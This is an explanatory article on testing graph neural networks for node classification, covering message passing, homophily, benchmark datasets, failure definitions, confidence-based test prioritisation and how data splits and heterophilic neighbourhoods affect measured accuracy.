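# Reliability Testing of Graph Neural Networks: Failure Modes in Node Classification

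## Node classification with graph neural networks, and what counts as a failure

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that send each other money, or products that shoppers buy together. The items are the nodes of a graph and the connections are its links. Each node has features, which are numbers that describe it. A paper's features might record which words it contains. In node classification, some nodes also have a known label, such as a paper's subject, and the model predicts the labels of the others. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, includes fraud detection among the fields that use graph neural networks. In that field, the nodes could be accounts and the labels "fraudulent" and "honest".

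Sorting papers by subject is an example of node classification at a realistic size. On the preprint server arXiv, authors and moderators assign computer science papers to 40 subject areas by hand. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) uses this task to test models. Each of 169,343 papers is a node, each citation is a link, and the features are 128 numbers computed from the words of the title and abstract. The models trained on papers published up to 2017 and then classified those from 2019 onwards, which is roughly the job of a tool that helps the moderators. An MLP baseline, an ordinary neural network that uses a paper's own features and ignores the citations, classified 55.5% of the test papers correctly. A network that also used the citations classified 71.7% correctly, about 16 points more, but was still wrong on more than a quarter of the papers.

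### From features to a predicted label

The better model was a GCN, the graph convolutional network that Kipf and Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). It works by message passing. In each layer, every node combines its own representation (at first just its features) with the representations of its neighbours. For the whole graph at once, one layer is

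$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row per node, holding the representations after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the original features. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link, with 1s added along the diagonal so that each node's update includes its own representation. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, each equal to the node's degree (its number of links) plus one. $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, which all nodes share. The function $\sigma$ is non-linear and typically replaces negative numbers with zero.

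The matrix form hides what happens at a single node $i$, which is a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\; h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$ and $d_i$ its degree. A neighbour with many links gets a small weight. (People usually describe this as averaging, though the weights don't add up to exactly one.) After the last layer a function named softmax converts each node's numbers into one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. Kipf and Welling used two layers, so each prediction drew on nodes up to two links away.

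One round is easy to do by hand. Take five papers, of which A, B and C are about machine learning and D and E about operating systems. The links are A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C and D–E. Give each paper a single feature that is positive if its wording suggests machine learning and negative if it suggests operating systems. To keep the arithmetic short, set $W$ to 1, leave out $\sigma$, and take the sign of the result as the prediction. For paper D, with degree 2, the neighbours are A (degree 3) and E (degree 1):

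$$h_D = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3\cdot 4}} + \frac{-1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 3}} + \frac{0}{\sqrt{3\cdot 2}} = 0.577 - 0.333 + 0 = 0.244.$$

| Paper | True subject | Degree | Own feature | After one round | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | machine learning | 3 | 2 | 0.21 | right |
| B | machine learning | 2 | 1 | 0.58 | right |
| C | machine learning | 2 | −1 | 0.58 | right |
| D | operating systems | 2 | −1 | 0.24 | wrong |
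| E | operating systems | 1 | 0 | −0.41 | right |

Paper C has misleading wording, but information from its neighbours corrects the classification. Paper E has no words that indicate its subject, and is classified correctly using information from D. The same use of neighbours' information causes an error for D, whose own text would have given the correct class. D is misclassified because it is linked to A, a paper whose wording clearly marks it as being on the other subject.

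### Homophily

What separates D from C is the company it keeps. The local homophily of a node is the share of its neighbours that have the node's own true label, which *AGS-GNN* (2024) writes as

$$h(i) = \frac{|\{j \in N(i) : y_j = y_i\}|}{|N(i)|}.$$

For D it is 1/2, for A it is 2/3, and for the other three papers it is 1.

A graph-wide figure can come from averaging the local values (node homophily, 0.83 here) or from counting the links that join equal labels (edge homophily, four of five, or 0.8). Both figures mislead when one class is very large. On Questions, a graph of users of a question-and-answer site in which 97% belong to one class, edge homophily is 0.84, yet the links have almost nothing to do with the labels. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, therefore recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts the agreement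 that chance alone would produce:

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge} - \sum_k \bar{p}(k)^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar{p}(k)^2}.$$

Here $\bar{p}(k)$ is the share of all link ends at nodes of class $k$. In the five-paper graph those shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so the chance term is 0.58 and the adjusted value is 0.22/0.42, about 0.52. A value of 1 means every link joins nodes with the same label. A value near 0, such as the 0.02 for Questions, means links join nodes with the same label about as often as expected by chance.

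A graph is homophilic if most of its links join nodes with the same label, and heterophilic otherwise. Payment networks can be heterophilic, since fraudsters often deal with honest users. *AGS-GNN* sets the threshold at an adjusted homophily of 0.5. It also reports that a homophilic graph and a heterophilic graph each contained some nodes whose neighbors mostly shared their label and others whose neighbors mostly didn't. This matters for testing because a graph-wide figure can hide nodes that the model classifies poorly. In a theoretical analysis, *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) relates the prediction for a node to the gap between the node's local homophily and the overall homophily of the training graph.

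Heterophilic links can still help predict a node's label. If papers of one class cited only papers of one other class, a neighbour's label would always reveal a paper's class. Platonov and colleagues measure this with label informativeness, the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the uncertainty about a node's label that is removed by knowing one neighbour's label. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) likewise notes that strongly heterophilic datasets can be as easy for graph neural networks as strongly homophilic ones.

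### Transductive and inductive settings

Node classification also differs from most machine learning in what the model may use during training. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and links, but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent during training. *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (Tanis, Giannella and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a co-authorship network in which each author's label is their main field. In an inductive test, the model is trained on the graph for 2000–2004 and evaluated on a separate graph for 2005–2007. In a transductive test, it is trained on the whole 2000–2007 graph with some of the authors' fields withheld.

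Kipf and Welling's experiments on citation networks were transductive, meaning that training used the features of every paper, including the test papers, but only 20 labels per class. A failure rate measured this way describes the nodes in that graph and is weaker evidence about future papers.

### The benchmark graphs

Seven datasets recur throughout research on these failures.

- Cora is a small citation network of papers in seven topics.
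- CiteSeer is a similar network with six topics and fewer links per paper.
- PubMed consists of papers on diabetes, and the label is the type of diabetes.
- ogbn-arxiv is the arXiv task of Hu and colleagues.
- ogbn-products links Amazon products that customers buy together, and the label is the product category.
- Roman-empire turns the Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire into a graph of words, with links between consecutive or grammatically dependent words and the word's syntactic role as its label.
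- Amazon-ratings also links products that customers often buy together, but the label is a band of average review scores.

The last two come from Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, who wanted heterophilic graphs of a reasonable size. The sizes and homophily values in the table are from the 2022 paper by Platonov and colleagues, and the accuracies are from Kipf and Welling (first three rows), Hu and colleagues (next two) and the 2023 paper (last two). Training set-ups differ, so accuracies can be compared only within a row.

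| Dataset | Nodes | Classes | Adjusted homophily | MLP baseline, % right | GCN, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 0.77 | 55.1 | 81.5 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 6 | 0.67 | 46.5 | 70.3 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 0.69 | 71.4 | 79.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 40 | 0.59 | 55.5 | 71.7 |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 47 | 0.79 | 61.1 | 75.6 |
| Roman-empire | 22,662 | 18 | −0.05 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
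| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | 5 | 0.14 | 45.9 | 48.7 |

The GCN beats the baseline in every row, including on Roman-empire, where a word hardly ever has the same role as its neighbours. Roman-empire has a label informativeness of 0.11, the highest of the five graphs that the 2023 paper introduced. On Amazon-ratings, where label informativeness is 0.04, the links add less than three points.

### What counts as a failure

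Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization*, give the definition of failure that testers use. Let $Y_i$ be the reference label of node $i$, supplied by the dataset or a human annotator, and $\hat{Y}_i$ the class to which the model assigns the highest probability. Node $i$ is a failure node if $\hat{Y}_i \neq Y_i$. Paper D is a failure node by this definition. The definition is easy to apply, but some of its results are odd.

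The reference label may itself be wrong. *GraphCleaner* (2023) ranked nodes by how likely their labels were to be mistaken and examined the 30 most suspect in each of PubMed, Cora, CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv. On average, 39% of them had a wrong label, and many of the rest were ambiguous papers that spanned several categories. Because these were the most suspect nodes, 39% is not an estimate of the error rate in the datasets as a whole. The definition counts a failure when a model assigns a mislabeled paper to its correct subject, and a success when the model repeats the annotator's mistake. The reference labels in Roman-empire come from spaCy, an automatic parser, so a failure there means only that the model disagreed with the parser.

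*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) found that the reliability of labels from language models varies a lot between regions of the feature space, even within one class. A tester who relied on these labels could mistake a dense cluster of bad labels for a cluster of classifier failures. It seems sensible to recheck the reference labels of apparent failures before changing the model.

Some nodes lack the information that any model would need to classify them reliably. Minesweeper, a synthetic graph from the 2023 paper by Platonov and colleagues, contains such nodes. It is a 100-by-100 grid in which a random 20% of cells are mines. A cell's feature is the number of mines among its neighbours, and that number is missing for a random half of the cells. Whether a given cell is a mine affects only its neighbours' counts. For about one interior cell in 256, all eight of those counts are missing, so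 no model can do better than guessing "no mine", which is wrong one time in five. These wrong guesses count as failures under the definition because the output is wrong, but a better model would not avoid them.

The verdict is rarely this clear on real data. The best of 17 models in the same paper reached 53.6% accuracy on Amazon-ratings. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026), which rebuilt the dataset from raw data, puts all average ratings below 3.0 in one class, so a few reviews can move a product across the boundary. Part of the shortfall may therefore be irreducible, but the accuracy alone doesn't show how much.

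The opposite problem is a prediction that is right for no good reason. Random guessing among Cora's seven topics would get about one paper in seven right, and the definition would not count those guesses as failures. Leaks do more damage than chance because they raise a model's score systematically. In squirrel and chameleon, two older benchmarks made from Wikipedia pages, the 2023 paper found large groups of apparent duplicates, including 48 nodes with identical monthly traffic (the quantity behind the label) and the same 15 neighbours. With copies in both the training and test sets, a model could find the answer by matching neighbourhoods. GraphSAGE, another widely used graph neural network, was right on 51.7% of squirrel's duplicates and 34.7% of its other nodes. After the duplicates were removed, the leading model on squirrel fell from 68.9% to 35.9%, and from first place to tenth. Its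 earlier correct answers did not count as failures, but they were poor evidence of how it would do on clean data.

Finally, a correct prediction can be fragile. Deleting just the link between A and C in the five-paper graph leaves C with one neighbour, B. C's score becomes $-1/2 + 1/\sqrt{6}$, about −0.09, so the prediction changes to operating systems. C should still not be counted as a failure on the original graph, because the prediction there is correct.

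### Failure, fault and robustness

Software testers have long distinguished a failure, which is a wrong output, from a fault, which is whatever in the model or the data produced it. This distinction clarifies most of these cases. Yang and colleagues list the usual possible faults as a distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data the model meets later), limits in what the model can represent, and too little training data.

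ogbn-products shows how an experiment can isolate one of these. Hu and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on the best-selling 8% of products, and it got 78.5% of the test products right. With a random 8% instead, it got 88.2%. The architecture and the amount of training data were the same, so most of the extra failures trace to the difference between best-sellers and everything else.

Faults and failures don't correspond one to one. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or, like the leak in squirrel, it can produce correct answers as long as the test data share it. Identifying the fault also takes some judgement. Removing the link between A and D changes D's score to −0.5, which is correct. But if that citation is genuine, the data are fine, and the better candidate for the fault is the averaging rule, which treats every neighbour as evidence for that neighbour's own class.

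A correct output lacks robustness if some small change to the features or links would make it wrong. This definition means little until the tester states which changes count and how many are allowed. The changes must also preserve the true label. Deleting one citation does not change a paper's topic. In the Roman-empire dataset, however, many of the links represent the grammar of a sentence, so a model may be right to change its answer when those links change.

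Fragile predictions and wrong ones tend to overlap, and Yang and colleagues use this to find likely failures. They randomly switch off parts of a trained model, average its outputs over repeated runs, and flag nodes where the result is highly uncertain. Only a reference label can confirm that a flagged node is a failure.

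## How testing a node classifier differs from testing an image classifier

Images, like nodes, take a lot of work to label. More than 49,000 workers from 167 countries spent about nine years labelling the millions of photographs in ImageNet, according to *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019). Most methods for testing neural networks were developed for image classifiers, and testers of graph neural networks usually start by borrowing them. Some of these methods carry over well, but others rely on properties of images that nodes don't have.

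### How testers check image classifiers

Neuron coverage adapts an idea from ordinary software testing, in which a good set of tests should run every line of the code. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold. Stricter versions split each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and require the test inputs to produce an output in every section. Testers hope that tests with high coverage exercise more of the network's behaviour and so expose more errors.

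Feng and colleagues found little support for this. They used coverage to decide which of the 10,000 MNIST test images (handwritten digits) to label first. With a threshold of 0.75, 22 images were enough to match the coverage of the whole test set, so coverage gave little guidance on how to order the rest. They scored each ordering from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the misclassified images come first and a random order averages 0.5. Ordering by this kind of coverage scored 0.385, worse than random. Some other versions of coverage scored about 0.64.

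Surprise adequacy measures how far a test input is from the training data by comparing the neuron outputs it produces with those the training inputs produced. A tester then looks for inputs that span the range from familiar to surprising. Two versions of this method scored 0.658 in the same experiment.

Another approach is to change an image in a way that shouldn't affect its label. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after being rotated three degrees. If the classifier gives different answers for the two versions, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without needing a label. Researchers have tested driving systems in a similar way, by changing the weather in a street scene.

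### Confidence scores

The best ordering in the MNIST experiment, at 0.984, came from a much simpler idea: label first the images on which the classifier spreads its probability over several classes. If $p_1, \dots, p_C$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the $C$ classes, the three usual scores are

$$\text{DeepGini} = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c^2, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)},$$

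where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities. DeepGini has a neat interpretation. Draw two classes at random, each time using the model's own probabilities, and the score is the chance that they differ. High DeepGini and high entropy suggest an error, and so does a low margin.

The first four rows below are an example from Feng and colleagues, with entropy (natural logarithm) and margin added. The fifth row is an extra case in which the scores disagree.

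| Input | Probabilities | DeepGini | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

All three scores rank the first four inputs in the order 4, 1, 3, 2. For input 5, the classifier splits nearly all the probability almost evenly between two classes. Margin ranks this input second for labelling, while DeepGini and entropy rank it fourth because they also depend on the third class's probability. With only two classes, such as "fraudulent" and "honest", the three scores always give the same order.

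A tester can apply these formulas to nodes unchanged, because nothing in them is specific to images and a node classifier, like an image classifier, outputs one probability per class.

### What visible concepts add

An image has contents that a person can name, and a tester can use them to look for patterns in the errors. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, do this with the help of CLIP, a model that relates images to phrases, and so obtain the ten concepts that best match each image. For each concept $c$ they compute a concept failure ratio:

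$$\text{CFR}(c) = \frac{\text{training images with } c \text{ that the model misclassifies}}{\text{training images with } c}.$$

If 1,000 training images contained snow and the model misclassified 150 of them, the ratio for snow would be 0.15. A logistic regression then ranks the unlabelled images by combining the ratios for each image's ten concepts with the classifier's outputs, the image's DeepGini score and the labels of similar training images.

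Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count distinct faults instead of failures. They group misclassified images with similar characteristics and treat each group as one fault, on the assumption that its members went wrong for the same reason. With a labelling budget of 500 out of 50,000 ImageNet test images, CAFD's choices revealed about 405 distinct faults and DeepGini's about 380. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, a budget of 100 revealed 75 and 78 faults, against 68 in both cases for the best alternative. (The paper gives these gains as 21%, 22% and 31%, but the percentages are shares of the remaining distance to a perfect score.)

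It is unclear how much of this comes from the concepts. The concept ratios and the distances to training images had the most weight in the logistic regression, but the main comparison doesn't include a version of CAFD without the concepts. The concepts more obviously help the person who has to fix the model, since a tester who learns that errors are associated with snow can collect more pictures of snow.

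### Features that a person cannot read

In ogbn-arxiv, the model receives each paper as 128 numbers and its citation links. A person can't tell from the numbers that a paper is unusual.

This difference comes more from how people prepare datasets than from graphs themselves. The papers are readable, so a tester who keeps their text could compute failure ratios for topics or phrases in much the same way. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect that other encoders could replace CLIP for other kinds of data, though they tested only images.

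The problem is harder to avoid when the tester alters the features. Adding 0.1 to the fortieth of the 128 numbers may produce features that match no possible title, and no one can confirm by looking at them that the subject is unchanged, as they could with a rotated photo of a cat. Altering links raises the same doubt about the true label.

### One change, many predictions

An image classifier with fixed weights normally processes each picture separately, so editing one picture does not affect the prediction for another. In a graph neural network, message passing combines information from neighboring nodes, so editing one node can change the predictions for others.

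In the five-paper graph, deleting the link between A and C changed the prediction for C. It also changed the scores of A (from 0.21 to 0.67), B (from 0.58 to 0.59) and D (from 0.24 to 0.33). D kept its features and both of its links, but its score changed because A had one fewer link and therefore a larger weight. Only E kept its score, and a second layer would change that score too.

With a two-layer GCN, deleting a link can affect every node within two links of either end. If every node had degree $d$ and no neighbourhoods overlapped, the number of affected nodes would be

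$$2\left(1 + (d-1) + (d-1)^2\right).$$

*Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (Jami, Altstidl and colleagues, 2026) reports graph sizes that imply a mean degree of about 3.9 for Cora, so one deletion would reach about 25 of its 2,708 papers. Amazon Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, has a mean degree of about 36, so one deletion would reach roughly 2,500 of its 13,752 products. Both counts are rough because overlap between neighbourhoods lowers them and nodes with unusually many links raise them. Most of the affected predictions may well keep their class, as three of the four did in the small example, but the tester has to recompute them to know.

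A node classifier uses information from a node's neighbours, which affects how a tester counts trials. A thousand rotated photographs count as a thousand separate trials, but a thousand links deleted at once do not, because one deletion can undo or amplify the effect of another. Testing the deletions one at a time avoids this interference but requires recomputing a neighbourhood for each. Errors on an unaltered graph may also occur in groups, since neighbouring nodes share much of their input and the same misleading node can affect several of them. Confidence scores do not use this connection between errors. Yang and colleagues point out that methods designed for images treat each node as if it were isolated.

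### Test nodes in the training graph

People who test image classifiers keep the test images out of training. In a transductive test of a node classifier, the model trains on a graph that includes the test nodes' features and edges, and only their labels are withheld. This is fine for an archive that only needs to assign subjects to unlabelled papers it already holds. A payment company that needs predictions for new accounts has reason to prefer an inductive test, which keeps the test nodes out of training entirely.

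*Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) strictly separates the training and test graphs. Its training graph leaves out all test nodes, all validation nodes (which are used for tuning the model), and every link to them. Its test graph keeps only links between test nodes. This keeps the test data out of training, but it also changes the test inputs, because each test node loses its links to training nodes.

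Suppose D and E are the test papers in the five-paper graph. The strict split deletes the link between A and D, and that deletion alone corrects the prediction for D. D is therefore a failure node in the transductive test but a success in the inductive one, with the same features and weights. A tester who finds different accuracies in the two settings can't assume that the model gained from seeing the test nodes in training. Restoring the links to training nodes at prediction time would make the comparison cleaner.

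### Dependence on the split

Measured accuracy also depends on which nodes go into the training, validation and test sets. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* that changing this split could reverse the ranking of models. They trained four graph neural networks on the then-standard split of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and again on another random split of the same size. GAT and MoNet learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and this version of GraphSAGE takes a maximum over the neighbours instead of an average. The table gives the percentage of test nodes each model classified correctly.

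| Model | Cora, standard split | Cora, other split | PubMed, standard split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE (maximum) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On PubMed, the GCN dropped 9.5 points, from first place to joint last. Shchur and colleagues then averaged results over 100 random splits, with 20 random initializations for each. On Cora, the averages for GCN, GAT and MoNet were within half a point of one another, but each model's results had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a single split can't show which of them is better.

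The PubMed results suggest that this instability comes mainly from training rather than from the links. In the 100-split experiment, the test set contained over 99% of the graph, so every split tested almost the same papers, yet the GCN's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Nearly all of that variation must come from the random starting point and, probably more important, from which 60 papers (20 per class) supplied the training labels. MNIST supplies 60,000 training labels, and an image classifier trained on only 60 images would presumably be unstable too.

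The choice of test nodes also affects the results, according to a 2026 study by Jami and colleagues. They trained seven architectures on 15 datasets, using half of the nodes for training, and compared three ways of splitting the nodes. On 8 of the datasets, the most accurate architecture depended on the splitting method. Where they found a significant relationship between accuracy and the average local homophily of the test nodes, homophily accounted for 2% to 29% of the variance in accuracy across random splits.

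One splitting method sorts the nodes into ten bands of local homophily, then distributes each band's nodes evenly across the splits, class by class. On 13 of the 15 datasets, this gave the most stable accuracies of the three methods. Balancing the classes alone, the normal practice for images, was barely better than random splitting. The two exceptions, Wisconsin and Actor, have most of their nodes in the lowest bands, so the method had little to balance. Computing local homophily requires the true label of every node, so the method can improve a benchmark but can't help a tester whose nodes are still unlabelled.

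Large differences between methods persist when the split changes. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) compares GCNs pre-trained without labels against a simple baseline that spreads features across two steps of links. The GCNs scored higher on all ten random splits of Cora, by 3.0 to 5.7 points, and on all ten of CiteSeer, by 4.7 to 9.5 points. On Coauthor CS and WikiCS, the differences were close to zero and changed sign between splits.

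### Do confidence scores find misclassified nodes?

Dang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exploring the Limitations of Test Selection Techniques on Graph Neural Networks*, applied test selection scores used for image classifiers to graphs. The abstract lists 22 selection methods, 7 datasets and 8 models, but these numbers vary within the article, and its results tables cover 9 datasets. For node classification, they used Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, each with four graph neural networks. Each method ranked the test nodes, and the table shows the percentage of all misclassified nodes that appeared near the top of the ranking.

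| Ranking method | Top 10% of nodes | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Entropy | 18 | 47 | 70 |
| DeepGini | 19 | 48 | 71 |
| Margin | 29 | 65 | 84 |
| GraphPrior | 40 | 73 | 90 |

GraphPrior is a ranking method for small labelling budgets, designed for graphs. Among the scores borrowed from work on other neural networks, margin was clearly the best. DeepGini found about half of the errors in the top 30% of nodes, whereas Dang and colleagues report an earlier figure of about 90% for other neural networks.

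They suggest four reasons for the drop: confidence scores ignore the dependence between nodes, nodes have varying numbers of neighbours, graphs combine local and long-range dependencies, and graphs differ in size and complexity. All are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test any of them. The comparison with earlier work changes the datasets, networks, amount of training data and error rate all at once.

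The node classifiers were wrong more often than the image classifiers, and this alone changes how hard it is to find most of the errors. The image classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested were over 90% accurate, and some were over 95%. Another experiment by Dang and colleagues, in the same study, gives a rough error rate for their node classifiers. A random sample of $n$ labels estimates an accuracy $p$ with a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. They measured a typical error of 12.4 percentage points with ten labels, which implies that the classifiers were wrong on about 19% of nodes. Finding 90% of the errors by labelling the top 30% of ranked inputs requires 15% of those inputs to be errors if 5% of all predictions are wrong, and 57% if 19% are wrong.

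The higher error rate probably explains only a small part of the drop. Suppose the scores of wrong and right predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the top-scoring 30% of predictions contain 90% of the errors when 5% of predictions are wrong. If 19% of predictions were wrong and the curves stayed the same, the top 30% would still contain 83% of the errors. DeepGini found 48%, so it separated right from wrong predictions less well on these nodes than on images.

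Several results in the study suggest that links between test nodes aren't the whole reason for that either:

- Margin ignores the links just as DeepGini does, yet it found 65% of the errors in the top 30%, using the same models and the same nodes.
- On Cora, replacing the GCN with a GAT roughly halved DeepGini's advantage over random selection, although the links were the same.
- DeepGini found only 57% of the errors in the top 30% on MSRC21, where each input is a whole graph and the test inputs have no links to one another. (The other suggested reasons could still apply there.)

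Poor calibration (confidence that doesn't match how often the model is right) could also weaken these scores, with or without links. A cleaner experiment would train an MLP baseline and a GCN on the same nodes until they had the same error rate, then compare how many errors each score found. Until then, the safer conclusion is that confidence scores beat random selection on these graphs, and that a tester who wants a simple score should try margin before DeepGini.

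### Estimating accuracy and choosing nodes for retraining

To estimate how often the model is wrong, a tester needs to label a representative sample of nodes. Labelling the nodes with the highest DeepGini scores gives a misleadingly low accuracy, because high scores indicate likely errors. Dang and colleagues used five clustering methods to group nodes with similar output probabilities, then labelled nodes from the centre of each group.

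The gains from clustering were small. With ten labels, the best clustering method misjudged accuracy by 9.1 points on average and random selection by 12.4. With 100 labels, the errors were 3.4 and 3.9 points. According to the sampling formula above, random selection would need about 19 labels to match the best clustering method's error with ten, and about 130 to match its error with 100. These comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of clustering, because the best of the five methods at ten labels was not the best at 100, and a tester wouldn't know in advance which to use. On tasks that classify links instead of nodes, random selection was usually better.

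The third use of selected nodes is retraining. Dang and colleagues added selected nodes to the training data and compared the resulting accuracy with that from adding the same number of random nodes. The confidence and clustering methods, together with GraphPrior, beat random selection in about 61% of cases, usually by a small amount. Random selection beat seven measures of a node's importance in the graph, such as its degree, in 75% of cases. When 80% of the available nodes were selected, accuracy was 84.3% with random selection and 83.0% with the best importance measure. Dang and colleagues suggest that important nodes tend to resemble one another, so adding them teaches the model less.

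Retraining looked far more promising for images. Feng and colleagues retrained image classifiers on the top 10% of DeepGini's ranking and reached an average accuracy of 96%, against 83% to 85% for rankings by coverage or surprise. But they trained and tested on images altered by attack methods to fool the classifier. The original networks got every one of those images wrong, so they had much more room to improve than a node classifier that starts at 80% on ordinary data.

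## Nodes whose neighbours belong to other classes

The arithmetic of message passing explains mistakes like the one on paper D, where a neighbour's signal outweighed the paper's own text. An example with two classes is enough to show when they happen.

### What averaging does to a node

Give every node of one class the feature +1 and every node of the other class the feature −1. Take a +1 node with degree $d$ and local homophily $h$. It has $dh$ neighbours with feature +1 and $d(1-h)$ with feature −1. A simplified layer replaces the node's feature with the plain average over the node and its neighbours:

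$$\frac{1 + dh - d(1-h)}{d+1} = \frac{1 + d(2h-1)}{d+1}.$$

With four neighbours, the result is 0.6 if three of them share the node's class ($h = 0.75$) and −0.2 if one does ($h = 0.25$). A model that assigns positive results to the +1 class misclassifies the second node. The sign changes at $h = (d-1)/2d$, which is 0.375 for four neighbours and approaches 0.5 as the degree grows, because the node's own feature is just one of the $d+1$ values averaged.

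Real features are noisy, so these are expected values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sign of a node's own feature gives the right class 84% of the time. Averaging that feature with those of four neighbours raises this to 91% for the node with $h = 0.75$, but lowers it to 33% for the node with $h = 0.25$. With 40 neighbours and $h = 0.25$, the sign is right only about 0.15% of the time, because the expected average has the wrong sign and a larger neighbourhood leaves less noise around it.

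### Why a heterophilic graph can still be learned

The table gives the expected average for a node with four neighbours.

| Local homophily | Average for a +1 node | Average for a −1 node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

If every node has a local homophily of 0.25, the averages for the two classes swap signs. Training can handle this because the model only has to learn that a negative average means the +1 class. The hardest uniform graph in this example has a local homophily of 0.375, where both averages are zero.

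Ma, Shah and colleagues prove a more general version in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021). They assume that each class has one distribution for its nodes' features and another for their neighbours' labels. A layer's expected output for a node then depends only on the node's class, and the chance that the actual output is far from this expected value falls exponentially with the node's degree. The model can separate the classes as long as their typical neighbourhoods differ.

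A graph that mixes homophilic and heterophilic nodes violates the assumption. In the table, a +1 node with $h = 0$ and a −1 node with $h = 0.75$ both average −0.6. A model that receives only the average has to give them the same label, and training will fit that label to whichever kind of node is more common.

Keeping a node's own feature separate from the average of its neighbours' features, as GraphSAGE does, removes this collision. The first node becomes the pair (1, −1) and the second becomes (−1, −0.5). Noisy features make the nodes harder to separate, but the model can still rely on each node's own feature.

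### Two explanations for the errors

Researchers agree that graph neural networks often do badly on heterophilic nodes in homophilic graphs. They disagree about why. One explanation is that such nodes are rare:

1. Most labelled nodes have a local homophily close to what is typical for the graph.
2. Training fits the model to the relation between neighbours and labels among those nodes.
3. The relation differs for nodes with an unusual local homophily, so the model misclassifies them.

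On this account heterophily has no special role. Homophilic nodes should be just as difficult in a graph where most nodes are heterophilic.

Loveland and colleagues derive this symmetry in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*. They fit a linear model to nodes with degree $d$ and local homophily $h$, then apply it to a node whose local homophily is $h + \alpha$. The node's score for its true class, minus its score for the other class, is

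$$1 + 2b\alpha, \qquad b = \frac{d}{1 + d(2h-1)}.$$

The denominator is the numerator of the average above. It appears because training rescales the output until a typical node has a margin of 1. With four neighbours, a model trained at $h = 0.75$ misclassifies a node at $h = 0.25$ with a margin of −0.33, and a model trained at $h = 0.25$ misclassifies a node at $h = 0.75$ with a margin of −3.

In their synthetic graphs too, accuracy usually fell as a node's local homophily moved away from the graph's in either direction. The differences shrank when the graphs contained more nodes at every level of local homophily. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) found in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* that accuracy also falls as a test node's averaged features get further from those of the training nodes.

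The other explanation is that averaging damages the representation of these nodes:

1. Before averaging, nodes of the same class have similar features whatever their neighbours are.
2. Averaging pulls each node towards its neighbours, so heterophilic nodes move towards the other class.
3. Some of them end up with the same representation as ordinary nodes of that class.
4. No classifier that receives only these representations can label both groups correctly.

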